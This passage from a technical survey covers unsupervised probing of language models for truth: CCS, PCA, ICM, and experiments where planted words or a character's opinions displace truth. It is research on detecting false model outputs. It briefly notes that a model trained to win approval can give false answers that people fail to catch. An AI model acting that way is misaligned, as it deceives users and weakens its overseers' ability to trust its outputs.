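| Waterbirds, background | 86.0% | 93.7% | 86.9% | 93.1% |
| CelebA, gender | 58.0% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 87.4% |
| MetaShift, surroundings | 63.2% | 72.5% | 71.1% | 72.6% |

CLIP's 93.7% on Waterbirds is therefore a smaller result than it sounds, although it removes over half of the impurity that the baseline leaves. The DINOv2 clusters hardly follow the background. On CelebA the effect is very large, and the large number of clusters (1,089 on CelebA and 180 on Waterbirds) does not explain it, since random clusters of equal size would be about 60% pure on CelebA.

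Luo and colleagues separated the photographs by class label, then clustered each class with affinity propagation, which picks typical examples and assigns the rest to them. This method chooses the number of clusters itself and does not maximise mutual information or margins. Their figures show what varies most among birds of one type, or among people with one hair colour. They do not show whether GEMINI or TURTLE would divide all the Waterbirds photographs into two clusters by bird or by background. Neither Waterbirds nor CelebA is among TURTLE's 26 datasets.

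Luo and colleagues used the shortcut clusters to generate extra pictures, mostly for the rare clusters. Training an ordinary classifier on the enlarged dataset raised its accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 73.2% to 77.5%. Retraining only the last layer on a separate set of generated pictures, with equal numbers for each group of similar clusters, raised that accuracy to 89.5%.

HUME's argument is that a second network filters out spurious labels. Pairing CLIP with DINOv2 might well help on Waterbirds, because the background is prominent in only one network's features. It probably would not help on CelebA, where clusters of all three networks' features follow gender closely, so a labelling by gender is likely to be easy to learn from any pair.

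## Unsupervised probes of what language models know

A small classifier on pretrained features can also sort statements into true and false ones. A language model is a network that has learned to predict how a text continues. As it processes a statement, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a classifier that takes these activations as input. An unsupervised probe must learn to separate true statements from false ones without labels.

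Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, explain why one might search a model's activations for truth without using labels. The text a model produces reflects its training objective, which is seldom truth. A model trained to imitate people can repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to win their approval can produce false answers that they fail to catch. But truth is useful for many tasks, so training may also leave a representation of it in the activations. A probe trained on human labels would learn human mistakes, and nobody can label questions that people cannot answer.

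### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

1. Write out each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true, but nobody has to mark which.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations, φ⁺ for "Yes" and φ⁻ for "No".
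3. Subtract the average of all the φ⁺ from each φ⁺, and do the same for φ⁻. Otherwise the clearest difference between the two groups would be the final word.
4. Train a linear probe p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ is the logistic function that turns a logit into a probability. The training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

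The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would also make it zero, so the confidence term penalises that solution. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85, which means "Yes".

The confidence term works much like entropy minimisation. If the two probabilities sum to one, the term equals (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the answer the probe favours. Minimising it pushes the logit towards that answer, whether right or wrong, with a gradient of size 2p(1 − p)². The gradient is largest next to the boundary, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.004 at a logit of 3, where the gradient of the entropy is still 0.136. Like pseudo-labels, the term therefore acts mostly on the questions the probe is least sure about. The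 consistency term resembles the penalties on transformed pictures, except that the two versions of a question must receive opposite classes.

Unlike RIM, CCS neither rewards using the classes evenly nor penalises the weights. A probe that answered "Yes" to every question with certainty would have zero loss, and only the subtraction in step 3 rules it out. The subtraction makes θ·φ average zero over the "Yes" versions and also over the "No" versions, so the average logit is b in both groups. A consistent probe gives the two versions of a question opposite logits, so b must be 0. Its logits for the "Yes" versions then average zero, so it must answer "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others, though not necessarily in equal numbers.

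Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, moved closer to RIM's softmax classifier. They passed the scores of the two versions through a softmax, so the probabilities sum to one, and replaced the consistency term with a reward for entropy. This reward keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, whereas RIM's label entropy keeps the classes balanced.

Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so the method returns two groups without indicating which one is true. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better score, which requires labels. They also described a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined by "and", but did not use it for their scores.

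### Accuracy on ten datasets

The tests covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, with equal numbers of each answer. The averages below leave out T0, which had been trained on nine of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with the threshold set so that answers split 50/50 | 67.2% |
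| CCS | 71.2% |
| First principal component | 70.1% |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the better prompting method and the supervised probe. It was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1.

In a test closer to their original purpose, Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked it directly. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8% on the activations of the encoder, the part that reads the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those of the decoder, the part that produces the output. The encoder result is weak evidence that CCS can find correct answers when the model's output is misleading. Examples with correct answers affected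 the models in much the same way, so the prompt may have lowered accuracy just because it was unusual.

The fourth row of the table gives reason to doubt that CCS works because of its consistency condition. The first principal component is the direction in which the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻ vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds it without any consistency condition, yet it did nearly as well as CCS.

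Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where the full method reached 87% to 100% accuracy, the confidence term alone reached 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone only 60% to 70%. They argue that a probe with weights of a fixed length can become more confident only by turning towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore favours the most prominent feature, much as RIM's weight penalty favoured the speckle over the digit. This helps when truth is the most prominent feature, as it tends to be when paired statements differ only in their answer.

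### Any yes-no feature reaches the optimum

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the two conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no feature of the questions satisfies them. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question by any rule, such as whether its number of letters is even. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

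consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

so the loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's answer to each question is h.

A second theorem covers probes with probabilities between 0 and 1. Given any probe and any other way of classifying the questions, we can replace p⁺ by 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁻ on each question where the two disagree. The quantity inside the consistency term only changes sign, so its square stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same if it takes the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The changed probe then gives the other classification with the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues use this symmetric version of the confidence term because the original penalises confidence near 1 and near 0 differently. For a probe that returns the same number for every statement, the original loss is lowest at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

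This is the CCS counterpart of the argument that mutual information cannot tell balanced splits apart, and it has the same limitation. The theorems show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express them and that training may not find them. They therefore ran experiments to see what training finds.

### Planted words and planted opinions

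Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and k-means on three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They ran each method from 50 random starting points. A classifier trained with labels on the same activations worked well in all the experiments, so the activations did contain information about the right answer.

In the first experiment, each text was a film review followed by the claim that it was positive or negative. They then added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each text. Both versions of a review got the same word, so a probe that responded only to the word would give both the same probability and fail the consistency condition. A probe can pass by responding to the combination:

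| End of the text | Probability |
|---|---|
| positive, Banana | 1 |
| negative, Banana | 0 |
| positive, Shed | 0 |
| negative, Shed | 1 |

Each review then has one version with probability 1 and one with probability 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe ignores the review. With Chinchilla, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated the two planted words well. The result of CCS depended on its starting point, but it separated the words perfectly in a substantial number of runs. When the task was instead to name the topic of a text, the right answer stood out more than the planted word in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and k-means still did well.

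In the second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random word with the opinion of Alice, a character introduced as an expert. They chose at random whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods predicted her opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this with Chinchilla and T5, while the version of T5 that follows instructions needed more than one, and five were enough. The probe may not have tracked Alice's view, however. As Farquhar and colleagues note, it could have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice or whether both words occurred.

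The third experiment avoids that ambiguity. The prompt shows Alice naming the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. It doesn't include her answer for the text being classified, so the probe can't copy it. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, and so did every method on the instruction-tuned version of T5. The effect is weaker than with the planted words, but more worrying for anyone who wants a lie detector, because the probes reproduced what a character would say.

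These experiments show that prominent features can displace truth, but not how often this happens in unaltered data. Burns and Farquhar and colleagues disagree about how many features in a model behave like truth, and neither side has counted them. Burns has argued that there will be only a few, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs is consistent in the same way that truth is.

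### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger condition than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), assigns a label to every example in a dataset and scores the whole set of labels by

U = α Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that the language model assigns to label yᵢ when the prompt contains the other examples with their labels. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model has already learned. A contradiction occurs when, for example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem are both labelled correct.

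Checking all possible sets of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions, if necessary by changing earlier labels.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

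Collapse is a danger here too, because identical labels are easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, the labels almost always collapsed in a task comparing two responses, but rarely in one judging answers to factual questions.

The table compares Llama models trained on different sets of labels. GSM8K contains solutions to school maths problems, and TruthfulQA contains answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses to a user. The last task is to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote.

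| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blog author | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

The reference labels come from the benchmarks, except on Alpaca, where one human annotator labelled each example. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that their labels would have missed.

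Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses during further training, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Wen, Ankner and colleagues add in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's website, that the method cannot handle long inputs because the prompt must hold many examples. The scalable version they used for the assistant avoids this by retraining the model on the labels.

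### How much of the gain comes from coherence

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested the components of ICM. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Such examples make the task clear even when their labels are wrong. Repeatedly asking the model for labels, removing contradictions and putting the results into the next prompt closed 83% to 100% of the gap. This procedure does not explicitly use mutual predictability, though the repetition may raise it indirectly.

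They also found reasons to be cautious about ICM's figures. On TruthfulQA, ICM's rule for contradictions groups the answers to a question by their true labels, so one obviously false answer can reveal the labels of the others. When they ran Wen's published code on Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the run finished. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained roughly ten points, while their simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or dropped to near chance. They did not test ICM at that size.

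Shrivastava and colleagues describe mutual predictability as another form of margin maximisation, like the confidence term in CCS. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, repeated labelling and debate between models as all maximising the joint probability of a model's behaviours. It proves that this works when the model's prior closely approximates the process that generated the data. The sun poems break that condition, since nothing in the model's training would make a preference for them probable under its prior.

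### Anthropic's tests of 2026

Most of these benchmarks are favourable to unsupervised methods, because truth is prominent, the classes are balanced and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that lack one of these properties at a time. The group, which included researchers at Anthropic, tested CCS, PCA and the repeated labelling procedure on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also tested three remedies:

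- **Easy labelled cases.** The probe learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the same direction also separates harder statements.
- **Ensembles.** The answers of 128 or 256 probes go into a weighted sum. The probes are either random directions or the leading principal components, and the weights come from their agreement with one another or from their accuracy on the easy cases.
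- **A combination.** The probe minimises the CCS loss on the hard cases and the error on the easy ones at the same time.

To study shortcut features, they first altered the maths problems in GSM8K. Each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and they added a feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a professor agreed with that solution's answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's view is more prominent in the activations than punctuation or tense.

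Two other datasets already contained a competing feature. One contains political statements labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the other contains online comments labelled for toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt named the feature to look for, but the methods mostly returned the more prominent one.

| Test | Result for most methods | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Political statements, by accuracy | Followed political leaning more than accuracy | Ensembles of principal components |
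| Comments, by sexual explicitness | Followed toxicity at least as much | Repeated labelling |
| Computer commands, training set 99% or 100% safe | AUC of 0.75 or less | Easy labelled cases: 0.87 with the larger model, 0.67 with the smaller |
| Maths mixed with political opinions | About as confident on opinions as on maths | None |

No remedy helped in every case. The ensembles that avoided political leaning did not avoid toxicity. Using the easy labelled cases gave the best result in the table, on the commands, because this method does not depend on the unlabelled training set. But with the smaller model it did worse than CCS with balanced training data, which reached 0.75.

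The imbalance matters because step 3 of CCS subtracts each group's average. If every training example is correct, all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions false, so the subtraction also removes much of the difference between true and false. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did get much worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all of them were incorrect, which should be just as harmful, they did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

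The command data also contain a possible shortcut, because a weaker model wrote part of 58% of the safe sequences and no part of the malicious ones. A probe that detected the weaker model's style would seem to be detecting malice, so scores on these data could be too high.

For the last row of the table, Canavan and colleagues scored an equal mixture of maths problems and political opinions with the probe, and measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths problems. The figure is 50% if the two kinds of example get the same distribution of scores, and near 100% if all the opinions get middling scores, as they should. No unsupervised method or remedy reached 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUC above 0.8. In Anthropic's summary of the tests, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues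 (2026) report that repeated labelling ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

They also tried a remedy designed for CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping the pairs of activations into clusters and subtracting the averages separately in each, to remove features shared by a cluster along with the effect of the final word. On the maths problems with the professor's view, this was not appreciably better than ordinary subtraction for either CCS or PCA.

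Even these results benefited from labels, since Canavan and colleagues used them to choose the layer and to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true". They did not test methods that retrain the model, or ICM, which is much slower than repeated labelling. Their main worry is that someone who needs an unsupervised method because they have no labels also has no labels to check whether it has failed.

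A few human labels may correct such a failure. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people in different countries answer opinion surveys. For each of the three countries with the worst results, it then added four human labels on the questions where the labels were least certain. Accuracy rose for all three, and for Nigeria it rose by more than 30 points from about the level of guessing. Choosing the worst cases exaggerates such gains, because some of them probably did badly by chance the first time. The more accurate labels had lower coherence scores.
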